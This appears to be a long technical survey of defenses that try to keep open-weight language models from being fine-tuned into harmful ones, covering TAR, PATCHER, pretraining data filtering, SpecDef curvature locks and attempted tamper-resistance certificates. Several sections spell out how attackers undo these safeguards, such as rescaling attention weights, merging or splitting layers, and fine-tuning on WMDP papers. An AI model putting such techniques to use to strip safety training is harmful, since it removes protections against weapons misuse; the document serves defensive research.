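These defenses had been tested in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by their developers. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers then took the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select models that comply with any request but are too damaged to give much help.

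The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answers are. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores.

Of the five defended models, TAR's did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A less capable model also writes less specific and convincing harmful answers, so part of the 0.12 may be lost ability rather than resistance. However, this benchmark measures refusal, where TAR's developers had claimed only a small improvement.

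Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With Booster and three other defenses, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models for which they report this comparison.

Several of these methods were designed to resist weaker attackers, so the group also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. After the group tuned the defenses against this attack, Booster now cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another, and a variant of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

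So the methods offer some protection, at least against an attacker who stops early. That may help when people accidentally remove safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. It could also help if it makes attacks take more effort, which comparing the model before and after an attack can miss. The *TamperTest* benchmark instead tracks safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run.

### Simulating a longer attack

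If short simulated attacks protect only against short real ones, the natural remedy is to simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. TAR has to run a new attack for every update, which makes long attacks unaffordable. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses that change for up to 1,000 updates. The loss for these updates is

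α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the recorded damage added. The cycle repeats 15 times, and the whole procedure takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

The paper includes a bound on how wrong the defender's gradient can be, relative to its true size, when the real attack has T steps and the simulated one has S:

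error ≤ η · ( M · T + M′ · G · (T − S) ) + smaller terms

η is the step size, M and M′ measure how sharply the attacker's and the defender's losses curve, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Simulating an attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack, because it comes from the shortcut in the toy example. The bound also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data. It is a reason to expect longer simulations to help, and they did. Fifty simulated steps gave little protection, 300 gave much more, and beyond that the gains tapered off.

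The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered in full after an attack.

| Source of the attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| A second source | 70.4% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| A third source | 76.1% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

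PATCHER's advantage is large when the attacker's data resemble the defender's and nearly disappears with the third source. It also shrinks as the attacker uses more data. The default test attack was fairly mild, with mostly harmless training examples. The developers also ran these tests themselves, and such results in this field have not held up well over time. TAR's poor results call for some caution too, because a rival team chose its settings, but it did worse than ordinary safety training in all three rows.

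### How far the likeness to PGD training goes

In PGD training, the attack stays within its budget, so extra steps only search the same region more thoroughly. This is why training on seven-step attacks could prepare a network for much longer ones. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so more steps can move the weights further. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* explicitly drops the assumption that the change is bounded.

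A limit on how far an attacker is assumed to change the weights would mean little, because someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has nobody to hide the change from and only needs the model to stay useful. Limiting image attacks to small changes is more natural, because larger changes start to alter what people see in the image.

That leaves computing power as the limit on attackers, and TAR's limit is loose. Qi and colleagues estimate that each of their 1,000-step attacks took around 10¹⁸ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, the original training of Llama-3-8B took about 7 × 10²³. An attacker who used 1% of that could run thousands of such attacks, or one attack thousands of times as long.

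The inner loops also differ in how close they come to the worst case. The main evidence that PGD comes close was that runs from many random starting points ended at almost the same loss. Qi's five reruns are a rough equivalent for TAR. Changing only the order of the data moved the result from near guessing to near full recovery, so one simulated run is a poor guide to what the next might achieve. When results vary that much, a handful of sampled attacks, each 64 steps long, can't substitute for the worst case.

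Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost about 8 points of clean accuracy, but the robustness it gained has largely survived later attacks. TAR lost 27 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered the worst-case harmfulness score only from 0.88 to about 0.76. A large loss of capability doesn't guarantee even that much improvement. Two other defenses in *TamperBench*, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

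## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge instead of suppressing it afterwards, as TAR does. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which they read hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. If the developer removes the dangerous documents before that stage, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than recover it.

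In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, some with and some without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon.

### The filters

The first filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers. The papers come from a collection that experts assembled for WMDP, the same set of questions that TAR's developers used. The second filter, a small classifier, reads the flagged documents and clears some of them. More than nine in ten documents skip this second step, which saves a lot of computation.

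In a test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document the list flags. This removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Their weak filter differs only in the final stage, where it uses the classifier and drops 4.96% of the documents.

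Even then, the classifier clears a document only if it estimates the probability of danger to be below about 1%. In another version, the group set that threshold at 50% and used the classifier throughout, which removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents. So by the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter removed were probably harmless.

Building and running the filters added at most 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train one model. The overhead looks larger in machine time, because one filtering run occupied 80 graphics chips for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, compared with 15,600 for a training run. Many of those 80 chips may have been idle, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors.

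### What the filtered models know

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions with four options each, and many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone, so O'Brien's group removed those and kept 868. A second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, so random guessing still scores 25%.

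| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, which is roughly right. The strong filter lowers the average score by half a point, and the weak filter's gain comes almost entirely from one test of predicting a passage's last word. But none of the four general tests requires a written answer, and the damage TAR had done showed up in written answers.

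The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scores 64.6% on the first test. A more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining documents.

### Ten thousand steps

The main attack fine-tuned the models on WMDP's 24,453 papers. It went through them twice, a total of 305 million tokens (words and word fragments), in about 10,000 steps, each using 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The group ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using a method that needs less computation.

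O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model a post-training defense called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. Before any attack, this did better than filtering when the answer options were shown. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, much as fine-tuning on harmless text had restored the dangerous knowledge in TAR's model. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same Wikipedia text. They also resisted fine-tuning on the biology papers better, and O'Brien and colleagues claim more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training defenses. The comparison left out TAR because it needs a lot of computation and is delicate.

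The claim is more precise than most in this field because it specifies the attacker's data, steps and tokens. The attack took 17 hours on two chips and, by the usual rule of thumb, used about 0.04% of the computation that went into training the model. The attacker's data was also well suited to the questions, because it included the papers the experts used to write them.

However, the claim of "substantial resistance" lacks a threshold accuracy above which an attack would count as successful. The results are averages over the four runs, although an attacker would keep the best one. Because the filter, the attack and the test all come from WMDP, the experiment can't detect dangerous knowledge that WMDP omits.

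An attacker can also fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien's group hopes that a lack of data will limit attackers instead, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum covered the questions as well as the papers, and the attack used only papers, which came from a public database. An attacker could also collect such papers with the same filter used to remove them. So a lack of data will probably hinder attackers mainly where the knowledge is unpublished.

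### Putting the facts in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien's group generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the models' ability to use them.

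One reply is that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. This reply is less reassuring if the model does the searching. However, a model that knows no biology may be worse at finding the right papers, just as human novices search a field less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this on large models.

With circuit breaking added, the filtered models could no longer answer the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples, and attacks on the model's internal activations, better than filtering alone. Circuit breaking added little if any resistance to fine-tuning. No defense withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract, probably because the fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the prompt then supplies the facts.

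O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge by adding papers rewritten to contain many errors to the final stage of training. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's scores on dangerous questions. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered one. The filtered model was also easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to comply from almost any text. If so, filtering can't replace the refusal training that other defenses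 try to protect.

### Who has retested it

*TamperBench* provides no evidence about filtering, because Hossain and colleagues focused on models that refuse. They repeat a comparison by Casper's group, in which defenders report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. The published version of Casper's paper gives the defenders' figures in training examples, not steps. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps, so part of the gap may come from comparing different units. However, TAR's failed claim was in steps.

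The comparison covers only safeguards added after pretraining, so it doesn't include filtering. Casper and colleagues elsewhere cite filtering as a success, but their view is hardly independent, since their paper has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*. They do report one failure at a larger scale. OpenAI's own researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the model's size or the filter's quality caused the failure.

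Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the released models directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Besides proving the claim in the title, they describe a way to prepare a model for attack that takes little computation. A language model calculates how much each earlier word matters by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 leaves the products unchanged, so the model gives the same answers.

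But the rescaled model learns at a different speed. Suppose a query of 2 and a key of 3 give a product of 6. A gradient step of size 0.01 to increase the product raises it to 6.13. After rescaling, the query is 16 and the key is 0.375, so the product is still 6, but the same step raises it to 8.56.

Rosati's group fine-tuned the models on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

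| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which is more than their evidence supports. They never applied the rescaling that speeds up learning to the unfiltered model, so they didn't compare the fastest-learning versions of the two models. They did show that a developer can fake resistance without filtering, by rescaling a model so that it learns more slowly, but an attacker can reverse that rescaling.

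The test questions are a bigger problem, because Rosati's group used the full WMDP set, including the 405 questions that O'Brien's group had removed as too easy to guess. Training on WMDP questions can teach a model to pick the longest answer, a strategy that would score about 46% by itself. With only 100 test questions, each measured accuracy could also be off by about ten points by chance.

Even so, the retest weakens the original claim. After 293 steps and a single pass over the questions, the rescaled model with the strong filter scored 54.0%, close to the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scores on the full set before any attack. None of these studies repeated the 10,000-step attack with the rescaling and with the options hidden, which would be a much better test of whether the biology itself is hard to relearn.

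### Smaller models, very different numbers

Three other groups have filtered the training data of smaller models and measured how many tokens of fine-tuning undo the filtering. They count the filtering as undone when the model predicts text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million weights on the rest. Undoing the filtering took 85 million tokens of further training, or 92 million when neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry were also removed. Undoing RMU, a standard method for making a trained model forget, took 13 million. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from a web collection, and undoing the filtering in its model with a billion weights took only 0.1 million tokens.

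The difference probably comes largely from the unfiltered model that the attacker has to match. Shilov's was trained on the biology articles, so the filtered model had to learn their content. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned and tested on medical research papers, but even their unfiltered model had been trained on educational web pages, so learning how a research paper is written may be enough to catch up with it. A token count from one test is a poor guide to another, and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* can't be compared directly with any of these figures.

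More precise filtering seems to help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Compared with undoing RMU, undoing word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens, while undoing document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as many.

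Glarou and Jaggi also use the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. In a model with a billion weights, undoing the filtering then took 2.1 million tokens of training, twenty times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model. The method barely affected general text prediction, but it hurt performance on biology questions. And 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of the billion-weight model's pretraining data.

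Shilov and colleagues address the documents that a filter misses. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, let labelled documents on that subject change only that part, and delete it after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject tend to change the reserved part too, so deleting it removes some of what the filter missed. The method needs about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability, and fine-tuning undoes this method and strict filtering at about the same speed.

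A model may also infer dangerous knowledge from permitted data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. A linear predictor trained on 37 examples of the model's internal activations could still estimate how virulent flu viruses were. It did 77% better than one using the activations of an ordinary language model, which is a weak baseline because language models learn from very little genetic data.

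### What filtering costs

Filtering requires far less extra computation than adversarial training. It adds under 1% to the computation of pretraining, whereas each TRADES step takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter lowered general-knowledge scores by 1.7 points and the weak one by 0.1. TAR lowered them by 10.6 points on average.

But filtering the training data can't remove knowledge from a finished model. To use this method, a developer has to pretrain from scratch, and O'Brien's group had a $476,000 computing contract for its modest models. The developer may not find out that a filter is bad until the training run ends.

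## Attempts to prove that retraining must be slow

The evidence for TAR and data filtering comes from the attacks people have tried, and running an attack for longer or with a different setting has often changed the result. A few groups have therefore tried to prove, before a model is released, that retraining it will take an attacker at least a certain number of steps. Such a proof would be closer to the certificates for image classifiers.

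### What such a proof must establish

Rosati and colleagues give a precise definition in the paper that retested the filtered models. It starts from an attack protocol, which specifies the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step size and the way the attacker samples data. The attack succeeds once the loss on the harmful data, averaged over any randomness in the attack, falls to a threshold ε:

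τ(θ; A) = the first update at which the harmful loss is at most ε

Here θ is the released weights and A is the protocol. A tamper-resistance certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, such that

B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every protocol A in a stated family

If the family contains a single protocol, the certificate rules out only that attack. B is useful only if it is greater than 1, because an attacker who has not already succeeded always needs at least one update. The count begins after any preparation of the weights, so a guarantee about total work has to include that preparation separately.

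### Curvature and the step size

Most attempts to find such a B rely on curvature. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is 0 at release, and the harmful loss is ½(w − 1)². Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error, w − 1, by 1 − η at each update. Any step size between 0 and 2 therefore reduces the error, and a step size of 1 removes it in one update.

Storing the same weight in different units, as u with w = 100u, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the loss ½(100u − 1)². The curvature (second derivative) is now 10,000 instead of 1, so each update multiplies the error by 1 − 10,000η, and training converges only if the step size η is below 0.0002. With a step size of 0.01, the error grows 99-fold at every update.

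The attacker can easily respond by using a step size of 0.0001, which reaches the target in one update, or by converting u back to w, which restores the original problem.

High curvature slows training more when only some directions have it. If a second weight v adds ½(v − 1)² to the loss, the steep direction still limits the step size, and with a step size of 0.0001 each update removes only 0.01% of the error in v. Reducing that error tenfold takes about 23,000 updates. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10,000, is called the condition number. Converting u back to w lowers the condition number to 1, and a single update is enough again.

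In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the condition number to define a model that is hard to retrain. They assume a linear model and an attacker who leaves it unchanged and trains only a new final layer on its outputs. The model counts as immunized if it makes the condition number much larger for the harmful task but no larger for its original task, and still performs well on the original task. This is impossible if the data for the two tasks vary in exactly the same directions. Even an immunized model gives little protection if its matrix is invertible, because the attacker can multiply the outputs by the inverse to recover the raw inputs and train on those.

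### Raising the curvature of a language model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, applied the idea to large networks, where the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, that is too large to compute. They proved a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value that grows with the largest singular value of a single weight matrix. For example, in a three-layer network, the second derivative linking the first and third layers contains the second layer's matrix as a factor, so scaling up that matrix scales up the curvature. The bound also depends on the data and on how well the layers' main directions line up, and it can be close to zero if those directions line up badly.

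SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a factor α, and adds a layer that divides by α. Suppose a layer doubles its input. With α = 10,000, SpecDef replaces it with a layer that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001. The output is the same, but the loss is now extremely sensitive to the second weight. If the input and the slope of the loss are both 1, an update with a step size of 0.00001 now moves the output by 4,000, whereas it would have moved the original layer's output by 0.00001.

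An attacker can take smaller steps, but computers round away changes that are too small. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models fail to learn at step sizes below 10⁻⁶. They choose α to force the attacker below that limit. (Higher-precision arithmetic would presumably lower the limit.)

Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds, and benchmark scores change by at most one point even with α at one billion. Its main drawback is that it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. An earlier version, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, was explicitly meant to block training for any task. A companion paper from 2026 develops curvature control for particular kinds of data, with guarantees that depend on assumptions about the attack.

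### How well the lock works

Rosati's group tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an unlearning method had removed biology knowledge. The attacker fine-tuned it on WMDP material at five step sizes, aiming for 60% accuracy. Earlier defenses failed once the step size was large enough. With TAR, the model was still at 31% accuracy after 510 steps at a step size of 10⁻⁶, but passed 60% after about 66 steps at 10⁻⁵. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run diverged within about 20 steps, meaning that a standard measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary text at least doubled.

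A smaller α can help the attacker. The table shows attacks that train Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests at a step size of 10⁻⁶. A run ends when the harmfulness score passes 0.6 or the model diverges. The figures are averages over three runs.

| α | Steps until the run ended | Harmfulness score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | 293 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.62 |
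| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.04 |

In each of the two middle rows, at least one run diverged. But the average scores are above 0.6, so other runs must have reached the target. At α = 10,000, they did so more than ten times sooner than without the defense. Higher curvature means larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it stays stable. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this effect and recommend SpecDef only with a large α.

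They also tried optimizers that adapt to curvature. The best of these, Muon, reached the biology target in 140 steps at α = 1,000, compared with 316 on the unmodified model, but every run diverged at α = 100,000. They also tested Newton's method, which uses the whole Hessian, on a toy network small enough to compute it. Accuracy was 62.5% without SpecDef and 62.1% with it. Newton's method hardly worked even without SpecDef, so the test provides little evidence about the defense.

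### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

The bound on curvature is a genuine lower bound, but the step from curvature to training time is weaker. Rosati and colleagues rely on standard results about gradient descent. One concerns Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent, on a convex loss whose curvature is at most L. To come within ε of the lowest loss from a starting distance d, the number of updates k should satisfy

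k ≥ √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

The proof shows that this many updates are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. In the one-weight example, one update was enough even at a curvature of 10,000. No method that uses only gradients has a much better guarantee for the worst loss function with that curvature, but a particular model's loss may be far from that worst case.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise the same objection to the bound that Zheng's group used, and prove a lower bound on the loss that remains. They assume that the loss curves upward in every direction and that the attacker computes each gradient on the whole dataset. In simplified form, with losses measured above the minimum and κ for the condition number, it is

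loss after t updates ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ · starting loss − a term that grows with the squared gradients along the way

A large condition number therefore slows the attacker only if the gradients also stay small. If the two-weight model started with the right v and the wrong u, its condition number would still be 10,000, but one update would correct u.

Even this bound is not a certificate in the sense defined above, because the defender can't calculate it from the released model. It depends on the gradients during retraining, which depend on the attack. Language models' losses also don't curve upward in every direction.

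Nguyen's group turned the analysis into a training method, BECON, which raises the condition number and flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. Flattening had the larger effect. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, raising the condition number alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. Flattening alone cut it to 10.4%, and the two together cut it to 3.7%.

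When an attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only harmful data, the share was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after twenty and 50.2% after fifty. With a step size five times larger, it was 34.3% after five passes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

### Undoing the lock

The simplest attack on SpecDef is to multiply each added layer back into its neighbour. In the example, 20,000 × 0.0001 gives the original weight of 2. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this attack. They did not try to hide the added layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even if the layers were better hidden.

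They first proved that, in a network with bounded inputs and ordinary activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. A defender who wants very high curvature must therefore enlarge some of the matrices' singular values. The attacker can shrink them by splitting each layer into k layers, each with the k-th root of the original singular values. For example, three layers with a singular value of 100 each can replace one with a singular value of 1,000,000. For a network of n layers, this takes at most (k − 1) · n extra layers and leaves the outputs unchanged.

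On a model with one treated layer, the attack needed one additional layer for α = 10⁵, two for 10⁶ and three for 10⁹. Training then recovered the biology knowledge within 130 steps. In each case, the attack worked once α's share per layer had fallen to a few hundred, so the attacker needs only about one more layer each time α is made a thousand times larger.

The attack needs more memory and time when it treats every layer. Undoing α = 10⁷ in a 360-million-parameter model expanded it to about five billion parameters, raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and increased the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Most attackers could still run this, and merging the layers would require even fewer resources.

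Rosati's group concludes that controlling the speed of training can prevent accidental damage and deter unskilled attackers, but offers no security against capable ones. Its theorems establish this only for defenses that raise curvature. Developers could also try to trap the model in a poor local minimum or place its weights far from any harmful ones. The group rejects these alternatives based on earlier theory and experiments, but does not prove that they must fail.

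### Why removing information is not enough

A certificate could instead be based on the absence of harmful information from the model. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues asked whether removing all information about a harmful task guarantees slow retraining. They used mutual information as their measure, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent. For data filtering, the two quantities are the removed dataset and the model's weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions.

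Their first argument uses the rescaling that made the filtered model learn faster. Rescaling changes neither the outputs nor the mutual information, so a certificate based on information alone must give every rescaled version the same B. B therefore can't exceed the number of updates the fastest version needs. In a single run on a small language model, rescaling by a factor of 32 cut the number of updates needed to recover an unlearned skill from 280 to 25.

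This leaves open the possibility that even the fastest version is slow. A small counterexample rules that out as a general guarantee:

1. The input X is +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer Y equals X.
2. The model predicts a · X, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It always predicts 0, so its output contains no information about Y.
3. Since X² is always 1, the attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)².
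4. The gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 gives a = 1, and the model is now always right.

The harmful data did not influence a, so the weights contain no information about that data either. Any B based only on this lack of information can therefore be at most 1, which is no guarantee.

Conversely, retraining can take longer even though the information is intact. Suppose a model with one weight starts at 0 and trains, with a step size of 0.9, on a harmful example with label Y (+1 or −1) and a safe example with label 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.9Y. If it comes first, the safe example shrinks the weight to 0.09Y. The weight's sign matches Y in both cases, but an attacker with a step size of 0.1 needs about 21 more updates to reach the same loss when the harmful example came first.

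The counterexample heavily favours the attacker, because the input is already the answer. A language model that was never trained on text about a virus is unlikely to gain that knowledge in one update. Rosati and colleagues agree that their result limits what can be certified from information alone, and doesn't show that filtering or unlearning is useless.

### What a guarantee would need

A certificate has to bound the attacker's progress along every allowed path, in whichever coordinates allow the fastest progress. The simplest proof would show that no weights within a distance D of the released ones reach the harmful threshold, and that no allowed update moves the weights by more than r. The attacker would then need at least D/r updates.

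*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) contains an approximate version of the first fact. If the model's loss on safe behaviour is L, the highest acceptable loss is T, and the largest curvature is λ, the model stays acceptable for every weight change up to a distance of

δ = √( 2(T − L) / λ )

For example, δ is 0.1 when T − L = 0.5 and λ = 100. The formula ignores changes in curvature, so it is not a proof for a real network. By this formula, lower curvature is also better, but SpecDef creates high curvature.

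The safe distance also seems to be very small in practice. In a stress test, *Safety Anchor* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while keeping the total l2 change to its weights below 1. Harmful behaviour still returned, even though learning harmless tasks normally moved the weights by more than 2. The common optimizer Adam initially changes each weight by roughly the step size, so at a step size of 10⁻⁵, one update to a model with eight billion weights can cover a distance of about 0.9. The limit of 1 and the distance of 0.9 may not come from comparable models, but they suggest that D/r would guarantee only an update or two.

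### One way of attacking or all of them

An input certificate covers every change within the budget, however the attacker finds it. The results on retraining cover particular procedures.

| Result | Attack covered | What the proof provides |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Training a new final layer on a linear model | A definition based on an upper bound on the remaining error |
| Rosati and colleagues, on curvature | Gradient methods with suitable step sizes | A number of updates that is enough |
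| Nguyen and colleagues | Gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a loss that curves upward everywhere | A lower bound that depends on gradients during the attack |

An attacker can get around a minimum number of updates by using a different procedure. Merging layers requires no training, and neither do the weight edits that weakened SEAM and TAR. The full equivalent of an input certificate would have to show that no computation within a given budget can turn the released weights into a useful harmful model. None of these papers attempts that, and limits on arbitrary computation are very hard to prove. Cryptographers usually avoid this difficulty by proving that breaking a system would require solving a problem they assume to be hard.

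### Cryptographic and hardware proposals

Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, functional encryption and model compilation for security against skilled attackers. Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running. Functional encryption gives a key holder the result of a permitted calculation without revealing the underlying data. Model compilation would turn the network into a program that is harder to modify.

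*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a related plan to encrypt a model's parameters and manage the keys on the graphics chip, so that nobody can run or modify the model without authorization. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a frontier model. Casper and colleagues point out that a model locked to particular hardware is not open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently. They say the same of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and doubt whether it is practical for frontier models. They see such methods mainly as a possible intermediate stage, during which a developer can monitor how people use a model before releasing it fully.

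In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi tries to make a model harder to edit without a secret key than with it, while keeping the model fully usable. The developer keeps the key and publishes the model in scrambled coordinates, which leave its outputs unchanged. Choi proves that editing is harder without the key for edits that rescale individual hidden features in a two-layer linear model, a much more limited attack than fine-tuning a language model.

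## What separates the defenses that held from those that broke

The table compares the main image defenses on features that might explain why some claims lasted. The "worst case" column shows whether the defender either searched for the most damaging allowed change or bounded its effect when building the defense. Figures are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 unless a row gives another setting.

| Defense | Bounded, checkable attack set | Worst case handled directly | Gradients usable | Claimed accuracy under attack | Cost | After retests |
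|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | yes | yes, by search | yes | 47% | 8 points of clean accuracy, 8 times the computation | 44% |
| TRADES | yes | yes, by search | yes, if β is high enough | 56% | about 10 points of clean accuracy, 9 times the computation | 53% |
| Cascade adversarial training | yes | partly | yes | 15–16% at 4/255 | training two networks | 15% |
| Training on interval bounds | yes | yes, by an upper bound | not needed | 32%, proved | clean accuracy of only 49.5% | holds, if code and arithmetic are sound |
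| Randomized smoothing | yes | yes, by an upper bound | not needed | 49%, proved (ImageNet, l2 radius 0.5) | thousands of passes per certificate | holds, if code and arithmetic are sound |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | yes | by a weak search | no | 80% | adversarial training on many more inputs | 30% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | yes | by a search that k-WTA misleads | no | 50% | 5 points of clean accuracy on top of adversarial training | 0.2% |
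| Diffusion purification | partly (number of tries left open) | no | hard to compute | 71% | about 100 extra passes per image | 47%, later lower |

### What a threat model can and can't explain

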